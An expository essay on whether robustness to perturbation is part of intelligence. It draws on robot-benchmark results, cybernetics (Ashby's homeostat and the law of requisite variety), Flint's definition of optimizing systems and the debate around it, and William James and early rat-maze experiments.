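# Robustness to perturbation as a component of intelligence: definitions, arguments and measurement

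## Goals, perturbations and robustness: the basic notions

Robustness is the extent to which a system keeps achieving a goal when something disturbs the system or its surroundings. Biologists apply the word to organisms, engineers to bridges and aircraft, and computer scientists to programs and AI models. Robustness also matters to theories of intelligence, because many of them tie intelligence to success in varied conditions. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, for instance, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. How much robustness should matter to these theories is disputed. Suppose two systems do equally well in ordinary conditions, but only one still succeeds when something disturbs them. The dispute is over whether that system is more intelligent or only more dependable.

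Suppose a household robot has to fetch a cup from the kitchen table, and it normally succeeds in 95 out of 100 attempts. Then somebody moves the cup to the far end of the table, the lights dim, the owner says "I could do with my cup" instead of "bring me the cup", and a motor in the robot's arm weakens.

The *goal* is the outcome, or the ordering of outcomes, by which an observer judges the robot's behaviour a success or a failure. Here the goal is the cup in the owner's hand; an ordering would also rank a spilled cup above a smashed one. The robot need not have any inner representation of the goal. A *perturbation* is a change to the surroundings, the inputs or the system itself that leaves the goal unchanged. All four mishaps are perturbations. If the owner asks for a plate instead, the goal has changed, and a robot that still brings the cup has failed. *Baseline performance* is how well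 the system does when undisturbed, which for this robot is 95 in 100. *Brittleness* is a large loss of performance from a change that looks small or irrelevant to the task, as when the robot succeeds on a white tablecloth and fails on a blue one.

### Three blanks in every claim of robustness

In *Robustness in a Variable Environment*, Gluck, McNamara and colleagues (2012) define robustness, for both natural and artificial systems, as "the extent to which a system is able to maintain its function" under perturbation. A function may be a purpose, a process or a level of performance, and a perturbation is any stress or change that could in principle affect it. Robustness is a matter of degree, and they picture it as a curve of performance plotted against some condition. For example, the original air-cooled Volkswagen engine started more reliably in the cold than its water-cooled competitors,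 so its ability to start was more robust to temperature. This doesn't show whether it also coped better with dirty fuel.

"The robot is robust" is therefore an unfinished sentence. It leaves open which goal, which perturbations, and compared with what.

Whether a system is robust depends on the goal it is judged against. A robot that always brings the cup but always spills the coffee is robust at delivering cups, even though it fails every time if the goal is to deliver coffee.

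The second blank is for a *perturbation class*, the set of disturbances the claim covers, with their sizes and, where needed, their probabilities. Gluck and colleagues show why this is necessary with an imaginary foraging animal. A single number describes its *policy*, the rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it has observed so far, and another describes the state of its environment. With the policy set at 4, the animal does as well as possible when the environment is near 2 but catastrophically when it shifts to 3. With the policy set at 9, performance is much steadier, but poor at the low environment values where the other setting can excel. They call the question of which setting is better "formally unanswerable in any absolute sense". The answer depends on how often each environment occurs and whether a single collapse is fatal.

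Measurements on robots show the same dependence. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm, by disturbing the simulated household tasks of an existing benchmark, LIBERO, in seven ways. Two of the models, UniVLA and a version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera, had almost identical success rates on the undisturbed tasks, at 95.2% and 95.3%. Adding distracting objects or shifting the target reduced UniVLA's success rate to 34.3%, but the other model's only to 72.3%. When the arm's starting pose was changed instead, UniVLA did better, at 50.3% against 43.7%. Which of the two is more robust therefore depends on which disturbances count.

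Which of two systems counts as more robust can depend on whether each is compared with its own baseline or both are held to a common standard of success. Suppose that in dim light the cup robot drops from 95 successes to 76, while a rival drops from 70 to 67. The rival is more robust relative to its own baseline, since it loses a much smaller share of its successes, but the cup robot is more robust by the common standard because it still fetches more cups.

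Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical analysis of robustness in machine learning, divide the same ground into four parts: a target that should stay stable, a modifier that changes, a domain of relevant changes, and a tolerance for how far the target may move. In symbols, a target T is robust to a modifier M if

d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in the domain D,

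where d measures the distance between two values of the target, α is the tolerance, and "do" marks that M takes the value m through an intervention. For the robot, T could be the rate of successful fetches, M the light level, D everything from daylight to a single lamp, and α five percentage points. The words "for every m" make this a worst-case standard with a yes-or-no verdict. One light level at which the robot gropes blindly is enough to fail it, whereas on the curve of Gluck and colleagues the same robot might look fairly robust on average.

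An alternative approach deliberately leaves the perturbation class open. For the computer scientist Gerald Jay Sussman, robust systems behave acceptably in more situations than their designers anticipated. His example in Sussman (2007), *Building Robust Systems*, is an autopilot that should try to fly an aircraft even after damage nobody planned for. He traces this robustness to designs with spare capacity and several different ways of doing the same job, and he recommends that programmers specify what a system should accomplish and let it choose among procedures. A cup robot designed this way would have the instruction "get the cup to the owner" and several methods to try, rather than the single fixed sequence of arm movements in a conventional program. Sussman acknowledges that when people use a system outside the situations they designed it for, they cannot be sure that it works correctly.

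Sussman's definition captures something that a fixed list of disturbances misses, since a designer can prepare for each item on a list. But it is an awkward measure, because the same product counts as more robust if its designers anticipated less. It is also hard to apply to organisms, from which Sussman draws most of his lessons. They have no designers, so "anticipated" would have to mean something like "met by their ancestors". Gluck and colleagues are more cautious about organisms. They argue that engineers can use theories to protect against conditions that no one has yet experienced, while natural selection responds only to past environments and tends to fit a population too closely to the recent ones.

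### Changes to the world, to the input and to the body

The four mishaps differ in what they alter. Moving the cup changes the world, and therefore the movement the arm must make. Rewording the request changes only an input. Dimming the lights also counts as a change of input, even though a lamp is part of the world, because the cup stays where it was and the same reach would still succeed. The weak motor is a change to the robot's body.

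Robotics researchers make similar distinctions. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) separates observation-level perturbations, which do not change the underlying state or the goal, from state-level ones, which may require different actions. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) distinguishes visual changes to the first camera image, semantic changes to the instruction, and behavioural changes to what an expert would do. These categories overlap. For example, moving a cup changes both the image and the correct movement, so it is both a visual and a behavioural perturbation.

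Disturbances of the body get less attention, but they can be severe. In physical trials, *RobustVLA* (2025) found that minor motor calibration errors and actuator delays caused large failures later in the task. The boundary between body and environment can also be unclear. Gluck and colleagues ask whether an animal's hormones and energy reserves belong to the organism or to its environment. They settle on the body as the intuitive boundary and treat fatigue and ageing as internal sources of variation. They also count damage to the policy as a perturbation, though an agent with a damaged policy loses nothing in an environment where any policy does well.

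The kind of change only roughly predicts how much harm it does. In 2025 Fei and colleagues found that the success rates of some models fell from about 95% to below 30% under modest changes of camera viewpoint or starting pose. Newer systems do better. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reports 99.0% on the undisturbed tasks and 82.5% on the disturbed ones, without extra training for the disturbances, and *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 96.75% and 80.03%. In *RoboSeed*, the robot succeeded in 94.92% of trials with altered lighting, 65.67% with a moved camera and 60.77% with an altered starting pose. Changes of appearance are therefore not always easier than changes of geometry, since moving the camera leaves the world and the arm untouched. *RoboSeed* also notes that the categories differ in difficulty, so the gaps do not establish a cause.

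A system can withstand rewording because it ignores the instruction. Across the models that Fei and colleagues tested, altered instructions reduced success by about 25 points on average, the second-smallest drop among the seven disturbances. When they deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce", success fell almost to zero, and models tended to keep reaching for the original object. A cup robot that behaved this way would fetch the cup however anyone worded the request, but would also fetch it when asked for a plate.

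Freiesleben and Grote hold that robustness is trivial if the modifier has no causal influence on the target. A robot deserves credit for robustness to rewording only if words affect what it does and it picks out the differences in wording that matter to the goal.

### Neighbouring notions

Several other properties pass under the name of robustness, in ordinary speech and sometimes in research.

An agent is consistent if it gets the same result each time it repeats a task under the same conditions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) study AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. They run each task several times and calculate consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate. An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails. They test robustness separately by injecting tool failures, changing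 the format of data and paraphrasing instructions.

Resilience is recovery after performance has dropped. A robot that knocks over a cup, rights it and delivers it is resilient. A more robust robot never knocks the cup over, but may be unable to recover if it does. *RoboRecover* (2026) tests whether robots can continue after their own errors, and compares the results with published robustness scores for disturbances introduced before the task begins. One robot policy had the lowest robustness of four, at 51.5%, and the second-highest recovery rate, at 54.00%. Another, Cosmos-Policy, reached 82.2% on robustness and 52.10% on recovery. The two-point difference in recovery is too small to mean much, but Cosmos-Policy's thirty-point advantage in robustness evidently did not give it a higher recovery rate.

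In the usual mathematical sense, a system is stable if it stays near a state, or returns to it, after being displaced. A robot arm that settles back onto its path after a nudge is stable in this sense. If the arm's elbow seizes and the robot finds another path, the robot is robust, even though it has abandoned the trajectory that a stability analysis would track. Jen argues in *Stable or robust what's the difference* that robustness concerns whether a feature persists under perturbations different in kind from those of stability theory, and that studying it raises questions about such things as a system's architecture, its ability to switch between functions, and its capacity to learn.

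Generalisation to new tasks changes the goal. A robot trained to fetch cups generalises if it can also fetch plates or fold a towel. A robot that fetches only cups, but from anywhere and in any light, may be more robust and less general. Machine-learning researchers often use "generalisation" more narrowly, for success on new cases from the same source as the training data. In that sense the cup robot generalises if it can fetch cups on new occasions under the usual conditions. Freiesleben and Grote argue that robustness presupposes such success. On their account, robustness can be a concern even when conditions in use match those of training, for instance because the training data were an unrepresentative sample, but most problems of robustness arise when the two differ. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, takes up their analysis and gives a standard example, a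 medical model trained on patients from a few hospitals and then used by doctors in many.

Learning can make a system robust, but it takes time and resources. The robot with the weakened motor drops the first six cups, then learns to grip lower and drops no more. It was brittle over the first hour but robust over the week, so a claim about a learning system's robustness must specify a period as well as a class of perturbations. Gluck and colleagues' imaginary forager does well in nearly every environment when it can measure its surroundings and reset its policy to match. But measuring takes samples, unlucky samples can mislead the forager, and the machinery for adjustment also uses resources. A fixed response such as freezing or fleeing may work better when a mistake would kill an animal before it could learn from it.

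### Three theses about robustness and intelligence

With the terms fixed, the opening question admits three answers.

On the *constitutive* thesis, robustness is part of what intelligence is. If two robots have the same baseline performance but only one still brings the cup when somebody moves it, that robot is to that extent more intelligent, regardless of how it works. Defenders of the thesis need to specify which perturbations count, because otherwise a concrete bollard, which keeps achieving its goal under almost any perturbation, would qualify as intelligent.

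The *evidential* thesis is more modest. It treats robust success as a sign of intelligence because, in many settings, a system could hardly succeed robustly without abilities such as knowing where the cup is or having a working model of its own arm. On this view, an observer who finds a simpler explanation for the success should stop treating it as a sign of intelligence. A robot that carries its own lamp can work in dim rooms, and a robot that never uses its instructions is unaffected when they are reworded, but neither fact is much evidence of intelligence.

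The third answer is that robustness is a *separate virtue*, as durability is in a tool. Gluck and colleagues give an example in which robustness conflicts with success. A bird may lay one egg or two, and two eggs attract more predators. In their figures, two eggs yield 1.1 surviving young on average and one egg yields 0.95, so selection favours two. When a predator is present, however, two eggs yield 0.2 survivors and one egg yields 0.9. The strategy that better serves the bird's goal on average is therefore the less robust one. Gluck and colleagues concede that a sufficiently broad notion of optimality can always include robustness, which gives a defender of the constitutive thesis a possible reply.

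Results from AI systems show that robustness and baseline performance do not always go together. This would separate robustness from intelligence only if baseline performance were the measure of intelligence, an assumption incompatible with the constitutive thesis. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), the robot model OpenPI had the best average under perturbation, 85.31%, though several others beat it on the undisturbed tasks. Rabanser and colleagues call robustness and the other dimensions of reliability "independent of raw capability", and found across 15 models that recent gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. Their finding is less direct evidence about robustness, because their overall score averages it with consistency and predictability, the two dimensions they single out as most in need of work.

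## Systems that return to a target after a disturbance

Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20 °C and then opens a window. When the room cools to 17 °C, the thermostat switches the heating on, and when the room is back at 20 °C, it switches the heating off. It needs no information about the window, because a three-degree error needs the same correction whatever caused it. Cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, began in the 1940s and explained goals in terms of this kind of correction. Its explanation is the oldest exact account of robust goal achievement.

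### Purpose as the correction of error

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) wanted to restore the concept of purpose, which scientists of the time distrusted. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the paper to wartime work in which Wiener and Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) define a goal as a final condition in which an object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. Behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to such a condition. They admit that "may be interpreted" is vague, and make the notion more precise with *negative feedback*. In negative feedback, the object's remaining distance from the goal controls what it does next, and signals from the goal restrain movements that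 would otherwise overshoot. A torpedo that homes on its target has a purpose in this sense. People design clocks for a purpose, but a clock does not have one in this sense, because its orderly movement leads to no final condition.

A snake striking at a frog is a harder case because the strike is too fast for anything the snake sees after it begins to alter its course. Rosenblueth and colleagues classify the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback, but also hold that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. These claims are compatible only because signals from the goal need to arrive "at some time", which may be before the strike. The timing matters a great deal for robustness because the snake misses if the frog jumps during the strike, whereas a homing torpedo turns when the ship turns.

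Feedback can also make a system fail if it corrects too strongly, even when it measures its error accurately. Suppose a machine steers towards a lamp and at each step turns back by k times its current error e, so that the new error is (1 − k)e. With k = 0.5, an error of 8 degrees shrinks to 4, 2 and 1. With k = 2.5, it becomes −12, then 18, then −27, and the machine swings wider until it misses the lamp. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this with patients who have a damaged cerebellum. When asked to lift a glass of water to the mouth, such a patient makes larger and larger swings of the hand as the glass approaches, and spills the water.

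Rosenblueth and colleagues rank prediction above simple error correction, which they find in both torpedoes and amoebas. An amoeba follows a stimulus, but a cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be, and a person throwing a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the stone and the target. They suggest that humans may differ from other mammals partly in how many such predictions humans can combine.

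### Ashby's homeostat

A homing torpedo can correct its course, but it cannot correct a wiring fault. If its rudder were connected in reverse, each correction would increase the error. In 1948 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, that could recover from faults of this kind. According to TIME's 1949 report *The Thinking Machine*, he thought it was the closest thing to a synthetic human brain yet designed.

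The machine that Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, describes has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Its goal is for all four magnets to stay near their central positions. A magnet that swings away from the centre makes its unit send out a current proportional to the deviation. The current runs through coils in the other three units and pushes their magnets, so every magnet acts on every other. Whether the pushes cancel or build up depends on the settings of the connections, which fix the direction and strength of each push. When somebody displaces one magnet, the following happens:

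1. The other magnets move, and their currents act back on the displaced one.
2. If the settings make the whole arrangement stable, these movements bring all four magnets back to the centre, and the settings stay as they are.
3. If the settings make it unstable, the magnets swing outwards faster and faster.
4. When a magnet passes about 45 degrees, a relay closes and a stepping switch in that unit moves to its next position. This gives the unit new settings, whose values Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers.
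5. If the magnets still swing out, the switch moves again. It stops at the first settings under which they return.

Each switch has 25 positions, so the four together have 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. The British Library (2016), in an account for general readers, describes the machine as cycling through its table as long as the output is not zero, but in Ashby's own description small deviations do not move the switches. The machine thus has an ordinary layer of correction that responds to disturbances and a slower layer that replaces the ordinary one when it fails. Ashby calls a system with both layers *ultrastable*.

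In one recorded run, the operator reversed the connection that fed a single unit's output back to itself. The magnet became unstable, the switch moved once, and the new setting happened to work. When the operator reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth worked. In another test, Ashby joined two magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together. Nobody had thought of this complication until the machine was complete, but the homeostat found settings that worked. This is robustness by Sussman's standard, which is acceptable behaviour in situations that the designer did not anticipate. However, the new settings depended on the fibre, and the machine became unstable again when the operator removed it.

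Ashby compared the homeostat with an ordinary autopilot. If a mechanic connects the autopilot in reverse to the ailerons, the wing surfaces that control roll, it will keep making every small roll worse. A homeostat in its place would also make the roll worse at first, but the growing deviation would trigger new settings until one of them levelled the aircraft. The aircraft might crash before the homeostat found that setting, because each failed setting lets the roll grow and, in Ashby's definition of trial and error, a new trial has to differ from the last but not improve on it.

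Ashby believed that animals adapt in the same way. In an experiment by Mowrer, a rat stood on an electrified grill in a box with a pedal that stopped the shocks. It jumped, squealed and bit the grill until it happened to press the pedal, and after the tenth trial it usually went straight to the pedal. Ashby argues that an animal which changes from one regular behavior to another must contain something that stayed constant, changed, and then stayed constant again, as the homeostat's settings do. This is hard to deny, but it doesn't show that animals search blindly for new settings. Ashby reaches that conclusion only by assuming that they adapt by trial and error as he defines it.

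Blind search also takes much longer as systems grow. If each unit has an even chance of drawing a suitable setting, and all must be suitable at once, four units need 16 trials on average and twenty need over a million. Ashby recognises that ultrastability alone is inadequate for large systems in which every part affects every other. In his later chapters he adds variables that stay constant for periods, which let parts of a system adapt separately.

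### The law of requisite variety

No amount of searching helps if none of the available responses would work. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, turned this point into a theorem, the *law of requisite variety*, which he presents as a game. A player called D chooses a disturbance, which is a row in a table. The regulator, R, sees the choice and replies with a column, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome. In one of his exercises, which he leaves the reader to fill in, the back wheels of a car are skidding:

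| Tail slides to the | Driver steers right | Driver steers left |
|---|---|---|
| right | car straightens | car spins |
| left | car spins | car straightens |

A driver who sees which way the tail is sliding can steer to straighten the car. If the steering is locked in one direction, whether the car straightens depends only on the skid.

For the general case, take a table with r rows and c columns in which no column contains the same outcome twice. To hold the outcome constant, R must use a different column for every row, because returning to a column brings a new outcome. After c rows R has no unused column left. The number of different outcomes therefore cannot fall below r/c. If V stands for the logarithm of the number of disturbances (D), responses (R) or outcomes (O), this becomes

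V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R),

or in Ashby's phrase, "only variety can destroy variety". A press photographer who meets twenty subjects that differ in distance and light needs a camera with at least twenty settings to get uniformly sharp and dense negatives. With five settings, there will be at least four grades of result. A thermostat that can only turn a heater on or off has two responses, and in a heatwave neither of them brings the room back to 20 °C.

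The law sets a minimum number of responses, but having that many does not guarantee successful regulation. A driver who steers at random has two responses, but they do not depend on the skid, so the outcome varies as much as it would with the steering locked. A driver who always steers the wrong way reduces the outcomes to one, but that outcome is a spin. The responses must also be matched correctly to the disturbances, and Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, later argued that this requires a model of the thing regulated.

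Ashby also allows for surroundings that absorb disturbances without help from R. If the same outcome can occur up to k times in a column, the minimum falls to V(D) − V(R) − log k. This bears on the concrete bollard that threatened the constitutive thesis, the view that robustness is part of what intelligence is. A bollard responds to everything in the same way, so V(R) is zero, and its constancy comes entirely from the log k term, because many different knocks leave it standing. A defender of the thesis could therefore count only disturbances that a system cancels by varying its responses, which would exclude bollards but not thermostats.

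### Persistence and plasticity

If returning to a state after a push is enough for having a goal, then a marble in a bowl has one. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, in his lectures *Teleology Revisited* (1977), still defined goals by observable behaviour but tried to avoid this result. He gave two marks of a goal-directed process. *Plasticity* means the process can reach its goal by different routes or from different starting points. *Persistence* means changes elsewhere in the system compensate for a disturbance that would otherwise prevent the goal. His example is the water content of human blood, which stays near 90% because the kidneys and muscles take up or release water as the level changes.

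The marble seems to have both marks, since it reaches the bottom from many places and after many pushes. Nagel therefore also required the variables involved to be independent of one another. Within limits, any state of the kidneys is compatible with any state of the muscles, whereas the marble's displacement determines the force that returns it. The condition is difficult to apply, because in a working thermostat the temperature also determines what the heater does. The thermostat meets the condition only if we consider its parts separately, since a room's temperature has no effect on a heater until somebody connects them.

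### Flint's optimizing systems

Cybernetics separates a regulator from what it regulates. In *The ground of optimization*, an essay for AI alignment researchers, Flint (2020) instead considers the whole physical system. He defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move towards a small *target set* of states from anywhere in a larger *basin of attraction*, and keeps doing so despite perturbations. A team of builders together with their materials is an example. If somebody removes a wall at night, the builders replace it the next day, and the finished house still matches the blueprint.

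A later reviewer of the essay argued that the words "despite perturbations" add nothing, because a system still inside the basin after a perturbation will return anyway. The reviewer also noted that mathematicians already study such systems under the name of attractors, as Flint acknowledges. The first criticism is correct if the state includes everything a perturbation might change. But if "state" means only the position of a ball, a perturbation can change the shape of the valley, and therefore the basin, without moving the ball.

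Flint's leading example is a short program that finds the square root of 2 by minimising f(x) = (x² − 2)², which is zero when x is +√2 or −√2. At each step, the program computes the slope of f at its current estimate x, 4x(x² − 2), and subtracts 0.001 times the slope from x. It stops when the slope is almost zero. If somebody overwrites the estimate in the middle of the calculation, a change that would ruin most programs, the next steps push it back towards √2. Flint says that the starting estimate can be any number, and treats every number the computer can represent as part of the basin.

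That is too strong, as a little algebra shows. Each step replaces x with

x(1.008 − 0.004x²).

Near √2 a step reduces the remaining error by about 1.6%, so small disturbances die away. The bracket becomes negative once x exceeds √252, about 15.87, and then the estimate jumps across zero. It grows in size at every step once x exceeds √502, about 22.4. For positive starting values the results are:

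| Starting estimate | Where the program ends |
|---|---|
| exactly 0 | stays at 0, where the slope is zero |
| between 0 and 15.87 | +√2 |
| between 15.87 and about 21.0 | −√2 |
| between about 21.0 and 22.4 | +√2 or −√2, in alternating bands |
| above 22.4 | nowhere: the estimate grows without limit |

An estimate of 20 goes to −11.84 and then settles at −√2, which is a failure if the goal is the positive root. An estimate of 23 goes to −25.5, then 40.5, then −225. Both overshoot, which is the same fault as in the machine that oversteers towards its lamp. Negative estimates behave the same way with the signs reversed. The program also stops at estimates within about a billionth of 0.

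The basin for reaching either root ends at 22.4, and the designer can move this limit by changing the step size. Reducing the step from 0.001 to 0.0001 moves the limit to about 70.7, which makes the program more robust, but it then needs roughly ten times as many steps to converge.

Flint proposes three measures for comparing optimizing systems. *Robustness* is the number of dimensions along which the system can absorb perturbations and still tend toward its target set, together with the size of the perturbations it can absorb along each. *Duality* is the extent to which an observer can separate the part that does the optimizing from the part that it acts on. A robot is easy to tell apart from the vase it moves, but a growing tree has no such division. *Retargetability* is the extent to which a microscopic change can give the system a different target set while leaving it an optimizing system.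 Changing a few of the robot's memory cells can make it move the vase to another shelf, but no such change will make a ball roll to a different place.

### Testing the definition

A ball in a valley satisfies the definition. Its target set is the bottom and its basin is the valley. It withstands changes of position and speed but not of shape, since a cube would not roll back. Rosenblueth and colleagues would have excluded it, because they call an object purposeful only if it supplies the energy for its own behaviour. Flint includes it as a weak case.

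A robot could be added to the valley with the task of getting the ball to the bottom. If somebody builds a barrier across the slope, gravity leaves the ball behind it, but a capable robot lifts the ball over. The robot makes the system more robust, and Flint describes a continuous gradient from the ball alone to systems of this kind. The robot also introduces new weaknesses. One wrong bit in its memory could disable it, and a reversed sign in its code could make it carry the ball to the highest point instead. The system would then still tend robustly towards a target set, but it would fail at the original goal every time.

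A capped bottle of water is not an optimizing system under Flint's definition. The AI researcher Daniel Filan had used the bottle as a counterexample to earlier definitions of optimization, some of which seemed to count the cap as an optimizer because it keeps the water molecules in a small set of positions. Flint answers that the bottle has no basin larger than its target set, since a molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in.

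Flint also says that a satellite is not an optimizing system, because a nudge puts it into a new orbit and nothing brings it back to the old one. Elsewhere in the essay he gives a satellite as an example of a limit cycle, a repeating path that a system settles into. The first view is better, since an ideal satellite does not return to its previous path and so conflicts with the limit cycle example.

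A commenter on the essay asked whether adding a large black hole to the middle of a galaxy would create a system that optimizes for a bigger black hole. Flint replied that it would. He compared the system to a ball rolling downhill, agreed that it does not respond meaningfully to obstacles, and concluded that his definition was not yet a good definition of agency.

### Robustness or improbability

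Flint contrasts his approach with AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's, which measures an agent's *optimization power* by how improbable its result is. If p is the probability that an outcome the agent likes at least as much would arise without it, its optimization power is −log₂ p bits. For example, if only one in 1,024 arrangements of a kitchen would suit the owner at least as well as having the cup in her hand, a robot that brings her the cup has exerted 10 bits of optimization power.

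Yudkowsky's measure and Flint's definition can disagree. Suppose a device opens a safe with a million possible combinations. A random guess would succeed one time in a million, so the device scores about 20 bits on Yudkowsky's measure, even if the slightest fault in its memory would have made it fail. A ball at the bottom of a valley scores almost nothing, because it would have got there without any agent, yet it returns after every push. An observer can apply Yudkowsky's measure to a single result after the fact, but applying Flint's definition requires knowing what would have happened under other conditions. Usually the observer can learn this only by disturbing the system or understanding how it works.

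Improbability also leaves open which part of a system is the optimizer. Filan asked whether a person's liver optimizes for the person's income, since a person without one would earn nothing. Flint answers that the person and the surrounding economy together form an optimizing system, and that there is no fact about which organ in it does the optimizing. This avoids the absurd conclusion that a liver optimizes for income, but a theory of intelligence usually needs to say which part of a situation is intelligent.

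### Objections to the definition

Several commenters argued that the verdict depends on how an observer describes the system. One proposed adding any number of dummy quantities to the description, with a rule that resets them all to zero at every step. This makes the basin arbitrarily large while the target set stays the same size, so a trivial system looks like an enormously powerful optimizer. Freiesleben and Grote's requirement that a disturbance have some causal influence on the target would exclude dummies that do nothing, but it helps less with the commenter's more realistic example, a program that keeps setting a variable to 0 and appears more powerful if the variable can hold larger numbers. The commenter suggested preferring the simplest description, but expected that observers might still disagree about which description is simplest.

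Another reader changed what the system includes. A satellite without thrusters doesn't tend to return to its orbit, but atmospheric drag steadily brings it closer to becoming wreckage on the ground, so it is an optimizing system relative to that target set. With thrusters that correct its path, it becomes an optimizing system for the orbit, and drag becomes a perturbation instead of part of the optimizing. The same reader imagined a bottle whose cap lets water molecules in but not out, so that it would eventually collect all the vapour in a sealed room. When somebody raised a similar case, a container that collects water in its centre, Flint accepted it as an optimizing system that has nothing resembling agency.

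These cases are a weaker objection to a claim that specifies its goal and class of perturbations, because it already fixes the target and the disturbances. They do show that Flint's definition cannot distinguish optimizers from other systems until someone makes those choices.

A target set also fits some goals badly. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible has no final state to reach. A commenter proposed replacing the target set with an ordering of states from worse to better. Flint objected that every system moves up some ordering, so everything would count as optimizing. The commenter replied that a rock in a box does nothing in response when somebody moves it outside, so only an ordering that ranks all states equally would fit it. Flint came to think that an ordering might work if a measure of the degree of optimization gave such a flat ordering a score of zero.

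The off-switch objection is more serious for anyone who wants to measure ability by robustness. Flicking a switch is a tiny physical change, but it can stop even the most capable AI system from tending toward its target. Another commenter observed that a heated metal bar still evens out in temperature after losing a small piece, whereas a computer that loses a small piece may stop working. If we measure perturbations by physical size, the bar counts as more robust than the computer. The commenter who raised the off switch argued that any interesting measure of size requires knowing which part of the system does the optimizing, which Flint wanted to avoid having to know.

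That commenter therefore preferred to define optimization by the computation inside a system, such as planning towards a goal using abstractions, rather than by outcomes. This definition would exclude bars and black holes, but the commenter conceded that it would also exclude evolution. It also needs an account of planning that does not rely on what the system achieves. In a related case, a program solves the square-root problem by algebra in one step. It solves an optimization problem, but it does not converge gradually, so no one can disturb its estimate along the way and watch it recover.

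### From optimization to intelligence

Flint's essay defines optimization rather than intelligence, and its examples of optimizing systems include trees and balls. In the discussion of the essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah suggested a way to define intelligence in terms of optimization. A *task* is an environment together with a target set, and an object solves the task if adding it to the environment turns the whole into an optimizing system for that target set. The object's *performance* depends on how quickly the system reaches the target set and how robust it is to perturbations. The *generality* of its intelligence depends on how many different tasks it can solve and how well it performs on them. A thermostat, for example, solves one task well but has almost no generality. Because the test compares the environment with and without the object, a robot does not count as solving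 a task if the ball would have rolled down anyway.

The test may give a system too much credit. For example, accounting software and an accountant together form an optimizing system for correct accounts, though most of the relevant ability is the accountant's. Shah suggested also requiring robustness to changes in the human's behaviour. He noted too that observing behaviour alone can miss an ability. He could lock puppies in cages but would not, so an observer waiting for him to do it would wrongly conclude that he couldn't. He would therefore allow a target to be specified for each task.

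Flint liked the definition of generality and added that the object should solve its task across a reasonably broad range of environments. The reviewer who had found the mention of perturbations redundant set a stricter requirement, defining agency as optimization plus learning. Under this definition, an agent can steer many possible worlds towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in. The square-root program, by contrast, works on one function that its programmer wrote into it. If the programmer entered the wrong function, the program would converge on the wrong number just as reliably and could not detect the error.

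Shah's proposal makes robustness part of performance, and so part of intelligence, but it does not specify how to weigh robustness, speed and generality against each other. For example, one system might perform ten tasks under almost any disturbance, while another performs a thousand but fails whenever conditions change slightly. The proposal does not determine which is more intelligent, because it does not include weights for tasks and disturbances.

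## Reaching the same end by different means

A thermostat responds to every draught by switching on the same heater. If the heater breaks, the thermostat keeps signalling it to switch on, with no effect. Many writers on intelligence therefore require more than a return to a target. They call a system intelligent to the extent that it finds another way to its goal when its usual way is blocked.

William James (1890) gave this idea its classic form in *The Principles of Psychology*. Iron filings fly straight to a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against the card forever and never go round its edge. Romeo also moves straight towards Juliet, but if a wall stands between them, he climbs it or finds a way round. With the lover, James writes, "it is the end which is fixed, the path may be modified indefinitely". In his other example, bubbles rising from the bottom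 of a pail of water stay trapped under an upturned jar, whereas a frog in the same position explores until it finds the way down and out under the rim.

The frog has to swim away from the air to reach it. If it always moved closer to the surface, it would stay under the jar with the bubbles, so James's criterion requires more than error correction. He proposed this criterion as the mark of mentality in general. Fields and Levin (2022), in *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition*, credit him with a shorter version about intelligence in particular: "a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it".

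James's examples don't show how an animal finds a new way to its goal, since a frog that thrashed about at random would also escape eventually. To distinguish knowledge of the goal from luck or habit, an experimenter has to set up a situation in which these would lead to different behaviour. Several psychologists did this with rats in mazes.

### Rats on a changed route

Some psychologists of the 1920s thought that a rat learns a maze as a chain of movements, in which the feel of each movement triggers the next. In 1930 D. A. Macfarlane tested this by training rats to swim through a flooded maze to food. He then added a floor so the rats had to wade. Wading takes different movements from swimming, so a learned chain of swimming movements should no longer have worked. After a brief disturbance, the rats went through the maze about as accurately as before. Karl Lashley had already described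 rats with damage to the parts of the nervous system that coordinate movement. They dragged or rolled themselves through a maze they knew and still avoided the blind alleys.

In these cases the way of moving changed but the route stayed the same. Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik (1930) tested what rats do when the route itself is blocked. Their maze had three paths to the food, of increasing length, and the two shorter paths shared a final stretch. In training, the rats learned to take the shortest path, and to take the second when a barrier blocked the first near its beginning. For the test, the barrier was placed in the shared stretch, so it blocked both paths. A rat that followed its habits would turn back at the barrier and try the second path, but most of the rats went straight to the third. Later repetitions of the experiment gave mixed results.

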